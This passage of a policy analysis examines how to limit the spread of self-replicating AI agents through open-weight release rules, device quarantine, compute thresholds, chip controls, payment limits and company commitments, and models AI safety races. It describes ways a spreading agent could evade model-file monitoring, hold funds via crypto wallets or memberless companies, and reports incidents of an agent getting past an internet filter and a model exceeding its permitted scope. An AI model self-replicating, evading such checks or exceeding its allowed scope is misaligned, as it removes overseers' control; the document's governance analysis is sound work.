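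Anyone may run as many instances of an open-weight model as they can afford, subject to its licence terms. Nobody has to steal the weights, so one of the four parts of *RepliBench* becomes unnecessary. Open models accounted for about a third of the text processed in late 2025 by OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many models, according to data cited by Liu and colleagues. A rule requiring approval for every copy would therefore forbid much lawful work.

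Safeguards built into the published model offer little protection. Canal told Engadget that there is not yet a robust way to prevent an open-weight model from acting as a worm, and that almost any method of removing safeguards works.

A developer can't recall published weights, so publication is the last point at which one decision can affect every later copy. A regulator could require a self-replication test before release and block publication of models that can copy themselves. The test would need a wide safety margin, because people can train a published model further or give it better tools. A model that completes only half the steps of self-replication today might complete all of them next year without help from its developer.

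Such a refusal would hinder outside researchers, who depend on published weights to study these dangers, as the Fudan team did and as Anthropic did with GLM-5.2. It would also hinder small companies, which use the weights to avoid depending on a large supplier. A ban in one country would still leave its residents free to download models from another. Despite these drawbacks, a refusal is easier to justify for a model that can spread across real, defended machines than for one that has copied files in a laboratory on request.

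Developers of open-weight models cannot control much of the inflow, I, in the formula, because anyone with a copy can release it. Reducing survival then matters more.

### Making copies harder to sustain

Most of the measures that reduce survival are ordinary computer security. Bailey recommends installing security updates, isolating devices from one another and using good passwords. Britain already bans easily guessed default passwords on internet-connected products. Products that are hard to break into reduce R for every kind of malicious software, with or without an AI model. They also make unauthorised copying more difficult, which in Lo and Zhao's model widens the range of penalties that favour compliant systems.

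Internet providers can remove copies that get through. According to Nairametrics' *Anthropic warns AI could self-replicate on smart TVs, ovens within months* (2026), Anthropic's suggested defences include watching for large transfers of model files and letting providers restrict or quarantine infected devices. Providers used quarantine against Mirai, a network of hijacked household devices that disrupted much of the internet in 2016. They told customers about the infection and limited them to a short list of safe websites until the customers fixed it.

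Watching for model files will catch some copies, but it will also annoy some customers who download open-weight models for legitimate reasons. A spreading system could also avoid this check by fetching the files from a public website or leaving most infected devices without a model. But dividing a model among many devices requires sending a lot of data between them, and Tom's Hardware expects that traffic to be easy to detect. Providers could look for heavy traffic combined with attempts to contact unfamiliar devices, a pattern that a customer who has only downloaded a model would not produce. Cloud companies and banks can check for other signs when a system tries to rent machines or pay for them.

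Speed of removal matters as much as accuracy. If a copy makes a successor every two days, a provider that quarantines devices after an average of one day keeps R, the average number of successors per copy, at about 0.5. If quarantine takes a week, R rises to about 3.5. The owner of an infected television box may notice only that films load slowly and has little reason to look for the cause, so someone else needs both the duty and the legal power to act within hours.

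## Can rules on computing power and money limit how far AI systems spread?

An AI system needs a computer to run on and someone to pay for the computing time. Rules on computing power and money use these needs to limit copying. They can affect even systems with no vendor to sue and no developer applying for a licence.

Computing power is easier to control than the other things developers need. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, gives three reasons. Large computing sites use so much electricity that outsiders can detect them, sellers can refuse to supply advanced chips, and officials can count the operations that chips perform. Data and algorithms are much easier to copy and hide. Advanced chips also come from few companies. In 2023, fewer than two dozen factories worldwide made them, and TSMC in Taiwan, Samsung in South Korea and Intel in the United States dominated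 production.

Training the largest models requires a large site. Several laws apply to models whose training takes more than 10^26 operations. One Nvidia H100 chip running at 40 per cent of its top speed would need about 7,900 years to perform that many. Finishing in a month would take nearly 100,000 of these chips, which together draw roughly 150 megawatts, including cooling.

### Training a model and running its copies

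*Beyond Training* (2026) points out that most existing rules on computing power apply to training. But a model only has to be trained once, and the number of copies then depends on how many machines are available to run it. If a server with eight chips can run 100 copies of an agent, a company with 100,000 of those chips can run 1.25 million, and it can replace them all with a different model without buying any hardware. Limits on training can therefore delay a new type of system, but they don't cap the total number of copies across all types, as a limit on running capacity would.

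More computing power can also make a finished model more capable by letting it reason for longer, or attempt a problem many times and keep the best answer. *Beyond Training* notes that this sometimes takes as much computing power as a small training run. According to *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025), such heavy use gives cloud companies some control, because users may have to rent machines from a company that can check who they are. More efficient models weaken that control by letting people use their own hardware.

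A cap on running capacity also becomes looser as software improves. If the computing power needed to run a copy fell by two-thirds each year, the same chips could run nine times as many copies after two years. A government would have to keep lowering the cap to hold the number of copies constant.

### Reporting thresholds

A computing-power threshold determines which developers must report their work, test their models or follow other rules, but doesn't by itself limit how much computing power they use. The EU's threshold is 10^25 training operations. California's SB 53 sets it at 10^26 and requires developers to publish safety information and report incidents, with penalties of up to $1 million. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 required developers to report training runs above 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences, until President Trump revoked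 it in January 2025.

These rules depend on developers to report their own figures. Ansari found that the EU, the United States and Britain all lacked an independent technical way to check them. Developers can also improve an existing model through further training or teach a smaller model to imitate a larger one, and the new training may fall below the threshold. Rahman (2026) concludes in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* that developers could also avoid oversight by spreading training over many small sites, so rules should cover smaller computing clusters too.

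Better training methods make a fixed compute threshold less effective over time, even if every developer is honest. Suppose a capability takes 10^26 operations to produce today. The table shows how many it would take later if training became three or six times as efficient each year. These figures are calculated from those assumptions and are not forecasts.

| Time from now | Threefold improvement a year | Sixfold improvement a year |
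|---|---|---|
| Now | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| One year | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.7 × 10^25 |
| Two years | 1.1 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 |
| Three years | 3.7 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^23 |

After about 25 months in the threefold case, or about 15 months in the sixfold case, a developer could therefore produce the capability without reaching the EU's threshold. A law with a threshold of 10^26 would stop covering new models with that capability almost immediately.

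Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, estimated in 2024 that the computing power needed for a given level of language-model performance halved about every eight months. Its range was 5 to 14 months, or an improvement of 1.8 to 5.3 times a year. In December 2025, Epoch published higher estimates of the rate of improvement that were broadly consistent with earlier work. These estimates are uncertain partly because developers disclose little about their training methods, and some methods help large models much more than small ones.

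Regulators also have a reason to raise thresholds. Ansari reports that the computing power used to train leading models has doubled about every six months, so a fixed threshold covers more models each year, including some that are no longer unusual. One group of researchers has recommended raising the EU's threshold to 10^26. This would spare developers of ordinary models some paperwork, but models with a dangerous capability would fall outside the rules sooner.

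The EU's law allows updates to the threshold but sets no automatic formula for them. A 2025 American bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would make changes harder. The energy secretary could propose replacing the bill's threshold of 10^26, but Congress would have to approve the change, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

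The FRONTIER Act would instead base developers' duties on what their systems can do (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). This avoids the problem of efficiency, but regulators can't test every model to find out what it can do. A training threshold helps them choose which models to test first. They could add smaller models that do well on public tests or that many people start using.

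### Identity checks on cloud customers

Cloud companies rent out computing power by the hour, so they already know how many chips each customer uses and who pays. "Know your customer" rules would also require them to verify who owns and controls each customer. Ansari describes a proposal in which providers would count each customer's chip-hours and issue a warning as the total approached a threshold. They could do this without seeing the customer's data or code. But a customer could divide its work among several providers, so the counts would work better if providers could combine them.

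Executive Order 14110 called for identity checks on foreign cloud customers. A new American rule, which took effect on 19 November 2026, applies a narrower version to data centres around the world. According to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), companies need a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre if they know it will provide computing power above a set limit to companies based in China or several other countries. The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of chip speed, which equals about 760 H100s.

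Chip suppliers have to ask foreign data centres about their customers and keep records of the answers. If a data centre refuses to answer, the supplier must resolve the matter before selling to it. Data centres that already exceed the limit have 90 days to get a licence, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). Because the limit is based on capacity, it can restrict running AI systems as well as training them.

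The rule may face a legal challenge. The Commerce Department previously advised that selling computing time was not an export, because the customer receives no hardware or software. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the department had supported a bill to give it authority over remote access, which suggests it thought it needed a new law. The House passed that bill, the Remote Access Security Act, by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026, but the bill still needed Senate approval, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026).

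The rule was not designed to stop AI agents from spreading. An agent that rented eight H100s would use about 1 per cent of the limit, and the rule depends on a customer's nationality, not on whether a person is directing the account. A rule against self-replication would need a much lower limit. It could require a provider to confirm that a real person or company had authorised the account, and to check again if the account suddenly started many new machines.

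### Limits built into chips

Location checks are the most developed of the proposed controls on chips. A server sends a coded message to the chip and measures how long the response takes. No signal travels faster than light, so if a chip responds to a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds, the chip must be within 1,500 kilometres of the server. The owner could delay the response to make the chip seem farther away, but could not make it seem closer as long as its secret key stays on the chip. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain over several years.

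Chip makers have disagreed about whether tracking chips is practical. The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents Nvidia and other companies, called tracking requirements "potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Representative Bill Foster says Nvidia's representatives privately told him tracking was feasible, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). At the end of November, Nvidia announced that some cloud companies outside the United States would have to use its location-tracking software.

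Congress may soon make such checks compulsory for exported chips. Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, reports that leading lawmakers had agreed by early December to include the Chip Security Act in the annual defence bill, which had not yet passed. The March version of the Act would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require a way of verifying where the chips are, which could be location signals or periodic inspections. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, argues that inspectors should arrive with little or no notice, because owners could move chips before a scheduled inspection.

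A chip's location doesn't show what it is running. Other proposals would count a chip's operations or make it stop when its licence expires. H100 chips already have performance counters, but engineers designed them to find faults, not to resist owners who want to falsify the count. One proposed licensing system would slow an unlicensed chip to 1 per cent of its normal speed. Another would put thousands of small switches across the chip, each of which would need regular authorisation to keep its part working.

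Neither system is ready for use. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development and another four years before enough chips have the controls. If work started at the end of 2026, that point would come in mid-2032 at the earliest. If training efficiency improved threefold each year until then, a capability that needs 10^26 operations today would need only about 2.4 × 10^23. A chip rule designed for today's largest training runs could therefore take effect after many more developers could build systems with the same capabilities. A control on running copies might still be useful, because running many copies would still take many chips.

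Switching off a whole chip can also interrupt harmless work. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) therefore proposes chips that usually run at full speed but slow down AI work when necessary. It also notes that earlier designs mainly guard against people who should not have the chips, whereas a dangerous AI system may be running on a chip that its owner acquired legally. Location checks and export licences would not reveal the problem.

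Some protection for such cases already exists outside the chip. Blycha and colleagues describe an Nvidia platform that confines each agent to an isolated part of a computer and can use separate hardware to quarantine an agent that tries to leave. Companies can choose whether to install it, and it protects the machines it is installed on but gives them no control over copies running elsewhere.

### Priority for approved systems

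A limit that affects every system equally reduces the number of copies but may not change which type becomes most common. Suppose the two telephone agents each start with 50 copies, and the rule-bending one would again grow by half each year. The table compares three arrangements after three years.

| Arrangement | Rule-bending copies | Scrupulous copies | Rule-bender's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit on computing power | 169 | 50 | 77% |
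| Room for only 100 copies | 77 | 23 | 77% |
| Room for only 100 copies, with approved agents served first | 50 | 50 | 50% |

With room for only 100 copies, the rule-bending vendor can use its higher revenue to outbid its competitor for machines. The limit prevents 92 rule-bending copies, but also 27 scrupulous ones. If only the scrupulous agent has approval and its vendor has first claim on the machines, it can keep all 50 copies, and the rule-bender gets only the remaining machines.

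This depends on the approval test. If the examiners fail to notice that the rule-bending agent conceals the right of withdrawal, it receives priority too, and its share rises to 77 per cent as before. Priority also has little effect when there are enough machines for everyone.

Recent American rules on priority access to chips favour buyers by country, regardless of how safe their AI systems are. A rule published in the Federal Register in January 2026 allows some chip exports to China only if American customers don't have to wait longer as a result. Shipments to China and Macau may not exceed half of those to American customers. Congress considered giving American companies a broader right to buy chips first, but removed it from the defence bill for fiscal 2026 after Nvidia opposed it, according to Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026).

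The November rule is a little closer to an approval system. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that chips bound for the United Arab Emirates generally need a licence unless the government has already approved every company in the transaction. A government could use a similar list to favour operators that run only licensed AI systems, but it would need to examine what those operators did with the chips as well as who owned them.

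### Can an AI system own property?

Under current law, an AI system generally can't own money or a computer because it is not a legal person. Between 2022 and 2024, the American states of Idaho, North Dakota and Utah passed laws denying AI legal personhood. An Ohio bill from 2025 would also explicitly prohibit AI systems from owning property or serving as company officers.

These laws make little difference to what agents can do today. They prevent a court or government agency from recognising an AI system as an owner, but an agent can control property that legally belongs to somebody else. For example, a company might give its agent a payment card. The money is still the company's, even if no employee approves individual purchases.

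Agents can also make contracts for the people who use them. Nearly every American state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law under which two computer programs can form a contract even if no person reviews the terms. The parties are the people or companies using the programs, so if an agent rents a server, its user may have to pay for it.

Banks have to verify the identity of the person or company that opens an account, so an AI agent cannot lawfully open one in its own name. But creating a cryptocurrency wallet doesn't require a bank or an identity document, and anyone who has the wallet's secret key can spend from it. An agent with such a key can therefore pay for things even though the law doesn't recognise it as the owner, and a ban on AI personhood cannot prevent this.

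Companies might provide another way around such a ban. The legal scholar Shawn Bayern has argued that a person could set up an American limited liability company, write its rules so that it follows an AI system's decisions, and then withdraw, leaving it with no human members. The company would be the legal owner, so denying personhood to the AI would not obviously prevent this. But many states dissolve a company after 90 days without members, and courts might refuse to accept the arrangement. A legislature could remove the doubt by requiring every company to have a human manager who is responsible for its AI agents.

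Denying ownership to AI systems clearly benefits victims of harm, who can then pursue the person or company that owns an agent's earnings. If the agent could own them, its developer might claim that the agent alone should pay.

### Identifying agents and limiting their spending

An online shop that receives an order from an AI agent needs to know whether somebody authorised the purchase. Existing identity systems can show that an agent has permission to use an account but not, according to Blycha and colleagues, who is legally responsible for the agent or whether that person had the authority to delegate the task. For example, an employee might give an agent valid access to a company's account without having the right to spend the company's money. The shop could check this if the agent were linked to an up-to-date legal register.

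Identity becomes more important as agents deal with outside parties. The controls that Reid and colleagues propose depend on infrastructure that is still missing, including standards for agent identity. Without a common standard, a company can keep a list of its own agents but can't reliably use it to identify another company's agent.

Payment systems can record some of the user's instructions. With Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in 2025, a user could digitally sign a "mandate" that permits an agent to buy a concert ticket for up to $100 before Friday. The shop and payment company can then check the purchase against those terms. Coinbase's x402, also from 2025, lets an agent pay a website with digital currency without first opening an account there. This is convenient for small purchases, but it gives the website's owner less information about who is responsible.

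A spending limit can slow copying as well as prevent a large unauthorised purchase. Suppose an agent earns $3 an hour and costs $2 an hour to run. It can save $24 a day, so after two days it has the $48 needed to run another copy for a day. If its payment provider limits its spending to $50 a day, it can spend only $2 a day beyond its own running costs. It then needs 24 days to pay for the copy's first day, however much it earns.

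A spending limit should apply to the responsible person or company across all accounts, since an agent with ten accounts could otherwise spend ten times as much. Anonymous wallets make such a limit harder to enforce. But the companies that issue the most widely used dollar-linked digital currencies can freeze funds in a particular wallet, so authorities may still be able to stop an agent from spending them.

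### Objections to controlling access

Small models that run on ordinary devices escape most data-centre rules. This is a serious objection to relying on compute rules alone, since even a few copies of a dangerous system could do harm. The rules could still help limit the total number of copies, because by Anthropic's estimate even millions of household devices would provide little computing power. Unless small models become much more efficient or household devices much faster, a very large population of capable agents would still need data centres.

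Checks on cloud customers can also expose lawful users to surveillance. Ansari cites research in which software identified AI training with 95 per cent accuracy from power use and other signals, without reading the customer's data. But even an accurate detector produces many false alarms when the activity is rare. Suppose 1 in 100 customers is doing training that officials want to know about, and the software is wrong 5 per cent of the time, both for those customers and for everyone else. Among 10,000 customers, it would correctly flag 95 and wrongly flag 495, so about five in six alarms would be false.

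Governments can reduce the intrusion by checking small customers only for payment fraud and asking for more information as their use grows. They can also require a court order before a provider reads a customer's files. These safeguards protect most lawful users, but an unauthorised agent that uses only a few machines may go undetected. A rule aimed at such agents would have to cover far more customers than one aimed at the largest training runs.

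Companies that control access to computing power or payments could refuse it for reasons other than safety. Amazon, Microsoft and Google sell computing power while developing their own models, so they could use safety rules as an excuse to exclude competitors. Governments might also press them to cut off a critic. In 2010, Visa, Mastercard and PayPal stopped handling donations to WikiLeaks after it published American diplomatic cables, although no court had ordered them to.

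Published criteria and a right to appeal would make such abuses harder. An independent body could hear appeals from customers, and rules could require providers to continue service in the meantime unless there was an urgent danger. Built-in off-switches need stronger safeguards because a single order, or a hacker who gained control of the system, could shut down machines all over the world. Some designs would require several governments to agree before chips stopped working. That would reduce the risk of abuse but could delay action in an emergency.

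### The value of slower growth

A rule can be useful even if it only slows the growth of AI systems. Suppose a type of agent has 1,000 copies and doubles every three months. After three years, it has about 4.1 million. If a limit on computing power makes it double every six months instead, it has 64,000. A legislature that takes three years to pass a law would then have far fewer copies to deal with.

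Slower copying also gives people more time to remove unauthorised systems. If each copy makes a successor every two days and survives for three days, it leaves about 1.5 successors on average, so the population grows. If identity checks double the time it takes to rent a new machine, each copy makes a successor every four days. The average falls to 0.75 and the population shrinks, even though the authorities remove copies no faster.

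But the limit also slows useful systems, and its benefits can disappear if people do nothing with the extra time. They could use it to improve tests, investigate accidents and preserve their ability to work without AI, which they may need in order to penalise or repair AI systems. If companies keep buying chips while a rule stops them from using many of those chips, the number of copies can rise suddenly when the government lifts the rule. Limiting the supply of chips avoids this because companies still have to build and install the machines.

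## Can these rules hold when firms compete?

A company that is the only one to follow a safety rule pays for the safeguards and also loses customers to rivals without them. That second loss builds up over time. Suppose a firm that complies doubles in size every year, while a rival that skips the safeguards grows to 2.2 times its size. If they start out equal, the rival is about 1.6 times as large after five years (1.1^5 ≈ 1.61).

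Enforcement must cut the rival's yearly growth factor from 2.2 to 2, or by about 9 per cent, to cancel this advantage. If enforcement begins after two years, the same cut only holds the rival's lead at 21 per cent, and erasing that lead over the next two years takes a cut of about 17 per cent. The fines in the EU and Illinois laws look small compared with these cuts, though even a small fine would hurt a company that funds its growth from thin profits.

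### A race with one winner

The example assumes that both firms keep what they earn along the way. If whoever finishes first takes everything, a small advantage matters much more. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race of this kind between n teams. Each team has an ability, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest ability minus safety builds the first powerful AI. The AI works with probability equal to that team's s, and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams.

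Suppose no team knows anyone's ability, including its own. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning is worth se more to it than letting an equally careful rival win. The cost is an extra risk of ε in the one case in n where it would have won anyway. Teams stop cutting safety when the two effects balance:

se/μ = 1/n, so s = μ/(en)

or full safety if that comes to more than 1. Armstrong and colleagues also solve the game for teams that know their own ability and for teams that know everyone's. The table applies their formulas to a case where μ is 2, so ability varies over twice the range that safety does.

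| Chance of disaster | No team's ability known | Each team knows its own | Every team's ability known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More teams and more enmity between them usually make the race more dangerous. When every team can see the ranking, the leader cuts its safety just far enough that the runner-up gains nothing by cutting its own. The leader's safety level is then its lead divided by the level of enmity, e, so a leader takes less care the closer its rival is.

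A rule that required every team to take full safety precautions would let the leader win without risking a disaster. The losers would also be better off, unless they considered the winner's success as bad as a disaster. So in this model, teams can want a rule that binds all of them and still have good reason not to follow it alone.

The model leaves out disagreement about the danger. In it, every team knows how much risk it adds by cutting safety, and they all lose everything in a disaster. A real company that thinks the danger is slight would see a common rule as a pure loss.

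### When regulation helps and when it harms

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a race in which teams imitate whichever behaviour has been most successful. Careless teams advance v times as fast as careful ones, but a careless winner loses everything with probability p.

If the prize is close, two careful teams do better on average than two careless ones when 1 > v(1 − p), which gives

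p > 1 − 1/v

But careful behaviour has to survive meetings with careless teams, which always beat it to the prize. In a population split evenly between the two types, careful teams earn more only if

p > 1 − 1/(3v)

When the risk of disaster is between these two values, careful development is better for the teams as a group but careless development spreads, so regulation helps. Below the lower value, everyone gains from speed and a safety rule does harm. Above the upper value, teams are careful without a rule. If carelessness makes teams 10 per cent faster, as in the growth example, the two values are a 9 per cent and a 70 per cent risk of disaster.

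The lower limit is too high for AI if a disaster also harms people outside the race. Suppose that harm is ten times the value of the prize. The lower limit then falls to about 0.8 per cent, by a short calculation that is not in the paper. The upper limit stays at 70 per cent because the teams' incentives haven't changed, so regulation is needed over a much wider range of risks.

A race to a single prize also requires far stronger enforcement than the growth example. With a 10 per cent speed advantage and a 20 per cent risk of disaster, regulators would have to deny careless winners the prize about 62 per cent of the time for careful behaviour to spread. When both firms kept growing, a 9 per cent cut was enough. The strictness needed therefore depends heavily on whether AI is an ordinary growing market or a race. So far several companies have earned large revenues at the same time, but a developer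 whose AI could rapidly build better AI might turn the market into a race.

*Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) illustrates how the length of a race affects teams' decisions, using a prize of 10,000 and a benefit of 4 from each round of development. If the race lasts 100 rounds, the prize is worth 100 a round and dominates every decision. If it lasts a million rounds, the prize is worth only 0.01 a round, so teams care about the income from each round and about getting caught. For long races, Han and colleagues find conditions in which teams are too cautious and society would gain from more risk-taking. The 2020 extension also models a population where a few teams have many more connections than the rest, instead of one where everyone competes equally. Private and common interests then conflict less, and regulators can influence the whole population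 through a few prominent teams.

Another extension applies directly to company pledges. In *Voluntary Safety Commitments Provide an Escape from Over-Regulation in AI Development* (2022), Han, Lenaerts, Santos and Pereira model teams that choose whether to promise safe conduct and are punished only if they break the promise. This avoids penalizing useful speed when the risk is low and improves the outcome in all the short races they consider, but the result depends on punishing broken promises.

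### What companies did in 2026

In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement asking the US government to support international tools for slowing AI development. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that the signatories said every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone.

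Anthropic had changed its policy under similar pressure. In its Responsible Scaling Policy, it once promised to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Version 3.0, in force from 24 February, removed that promise, and Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The leader in Armstrong and colleagues' model behaves in much the same way.

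Yet both Anthropic and OpenAI held back work several times during the year.

| When in 2026 | What the company held back | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| February to June | Anthropic held back its Mythos model | Its own choice |
| 12 June to 1 July | Anthropic suspended access to two models | Legal duty, under export controls |
| August | OpenAI stopped some training of models meant for release for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold | After the Hugging Face incident |
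| August | Anthropic halted outside hacking evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks | After incidents with its own models |
| September | OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models | After an agent got past an internet filter |
| September | OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Its own choice, after the model failed to stay reliably within its permitted scope in internal tests |
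| November to January | Anthropic put off the main training of its next flagship model by at least six weeks | Its own choice |

The law forced only one of these seven steps. It may have influenced others, since companies facing lawsuits and investigations have reason to look careful, but the incidents probably mattered more. OpenAI said in August that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow with the models' capability, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*. OpenAI already had written rules before July, but an attack on another company led it to stop.

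NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* reports that OpenAI said the September pause had a "real competitive cost" and complained that it was making such decisions without knowing whether other laboratories had comparable standards. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in October that holding back Mythos had probably used up much of a lead of several months. The companies may have been far enough ahead to be cautious, or may have feared the next incident more than the loss of a few weeks. Either explanation fits these decisions better than the view that competitive pressure always overrides caution.

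Anthropic's latest delay is harder to assess. Amodei said the company wanted to protect its model weights better and improve alignment, which is how closely the model's behaviour matches what people intend (Landymore, *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, 2026). Smaller research projects continue, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026), and the company says it will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by January. It has moved dozens of engineers from improving capabilities to safety and security, and more than 100 other employees are to follow.

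Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical commentary, objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or can check the new one. Anthropic's prospectus, filed in October before it sold shares to the public, supports part of the account. In it, the company told investors that it had put off training a new model for more than a month and warned that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors. A company that misleads investors in a prospectus can face heavy damages, so the delay is probably real. But putting off a training run costs much less than withdrawing a product, and Anthropic released new models on 9 November. Its shares rose about 7 per cent on the day of the announcement, perhaps partly because index funds had to buy them.

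### From one company's pledge to a common one

On 12 September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called on the industry to improve AI models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. Anthropic committed to giving outside evaluators the same kind of access that employees have. Amodei left shared limits on the pace of development to agreement among companies, with government help, and global limits to diplomacy.

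Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to admit evaluators too. Elon Musk of xAI endorsed the essay but said that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Withholding them would not address the dangers of internal use. President Trump rejected a slowdown, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI vs Anthropic vs Gemini vs Grok* lists new products from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in the first days of October alone.

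Evaluators could still change the race, because a company that can see its rivals keeping their promises has less reason to break its own. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, information about ability raises the risk, but evaluators would reveal safety practices. OpenAI's plan to publish its models' progress at predicting text could help regulators set thresholds, but it would reveal ability, showing each company how close its rivals were.

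Evaluators have had less access than was promised. The blogger thezvi writes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the laboratories have let evaluators in but have not shown them everything an employee would see, partly to protect trade secrets. An evaluator who sees only what a company selects can do little to reassure that company's competitors.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and executives of six companies signed on 29 September, covers more companies but commits them to less. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia agreed to monitor their models, have an internal team check the controls, hire an outside auditor or evaluator and put an independent board committee in charge. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* notes that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements.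 It also doesn't name a common auditor or specify a testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, so each company can pick an examiner and a test that suit it.

The accord now has deadlines. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that, after a meeting on 3 December, the White House said the companies would hire auditors by the end of the year and have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. They will also "aim to" have their board committees review compliance by then. Outsiders will be able to check some of this, such as whether a company has an auditor, but they will learn much less about how good the auditor is.

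A company faces no penalty for missing the dates, whereas penalties made voluntary commitments work in Han and colleagues' extension. General law can impose a penalty in some cases. American consumer law forbids companies to deceive the public, and California's suit against OpenAI alleges that OpenAI did so. Investors can also sue a listed company over false statements. These risks encourage companies to keep specific promises but, unfortunately, also to word their promises vaguely.

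### Laws and a four-month doubling time

The governor of Illinois signed the state's audit law in July 2026, and the audits start in 2028, about 18 months later. In the growth example, the careless rival would be 15 per cent larger than the compliant firm when the audits start.

AI may change a good deal more over that time. Researchers track the length of the tasks that AI agents can complete at a fixed success rate, where length means the time a skilled person would need. Three publications from 2026 estimate that this length doubles roughly every four months: the UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, and *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* by Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead. At that pace, it would double four and a half times in 18 months, for example from one working day to about 23. The trend may not hold, and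 METR, whose tests supply much of the data, considers its measurements unreliable for tasks above 16 hours. Even if the length doubled only every seven months, it would grow about sixfold in 18 months.

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the walking tree in *The Lord of the Rings*, to say that they are slow. Some of the delay is needed to find and train auditors and to tell companies what the audit will cover. A law can leave the details to an agency, so that officials can change the test without waiting for the legislature.

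The better reply is that some duties apply immediately, without a new statute. Negligence law required AI developers to take reasonable care before any legislature had considered them, and what counts as reasonable changes as knowledge does. Every developer that read about the Hugging Face intrusion in July had to take more care with its own hacking tests from then on.

Negligence law can also counter a race to cut safety. In *The T. J. Hooper* (1932), two tugboats lost their barges in a storm because they had no working radios to receive the weather forecast. Few tugs carried radios at the time, but a federal appeals court held the owners liable, reasoning that a whole industry may be slow to adopt a sensible precaution. Similarly, once Anthropic has shown that a developer can work with outside evaluators, a victim can ask why another developer did not, so one company's voluntary step may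 raise the standard of care for its rivals.

The duty of care applies immediately, but a judgment for breaching it takes time. California sued OpenAI four months after the intrusion, and a contested case can take years. A company that expects to win the race before the verdict may heavily discount the damages. Negligence works best on companies that expect to still be operating when damages are due, while a firm that has to raise money next month may care more about its next model.

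### When companies want binding rules

Amodei argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026) that competition can also improve safety. He asks people who join Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down. Once a few have done so, he says, those companies nearly always take more interest in the practice. The evidence is his account of his own company, but the mechanism is plausible. Job applicants become part of the environment that selects among developers, and they favour careful ones. This pressure should work best for practices that applicants can see and that don't slow development much.

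Amodei asks for a law where caution would slow developers down. Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for research that makes later models more capable. It wants Congress to make every leading developer wait 60 to 90 days, according to Tech Trenches. That is four to six times as long as the wait Anthropic accepts on its own. The difference roughly indicates how much competition reduces caution, even at a company that says it wants more.

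Critics see commercial self-interest as a simpler motive. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, accuses Anthropic of lobbying for a training threshold of 10^25 operations, although leading models now use about 10^27. OhmyNews' *다리오 아모데이의 AI 속도조절론, 속내는 경쟁자 죽이기?* reports his complaint that a start-up could fall under the full rules just by adapting an open-weight model of that size. PYMNTS's *Experts Say Potential Frontier AI Slowdown Won’t Slow Adoption* quotes a software executive who says most business customers don't use the newest models anyway. She says a slowdown would save the laboratories billions in training costs and encourage rules against cheaper competitors.

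Dave Karpf, who studies technology and politics, agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can produce a race to the bottom. But in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he points out that Anthropic is currently winning that race, and he doubts that the industry should police itself.

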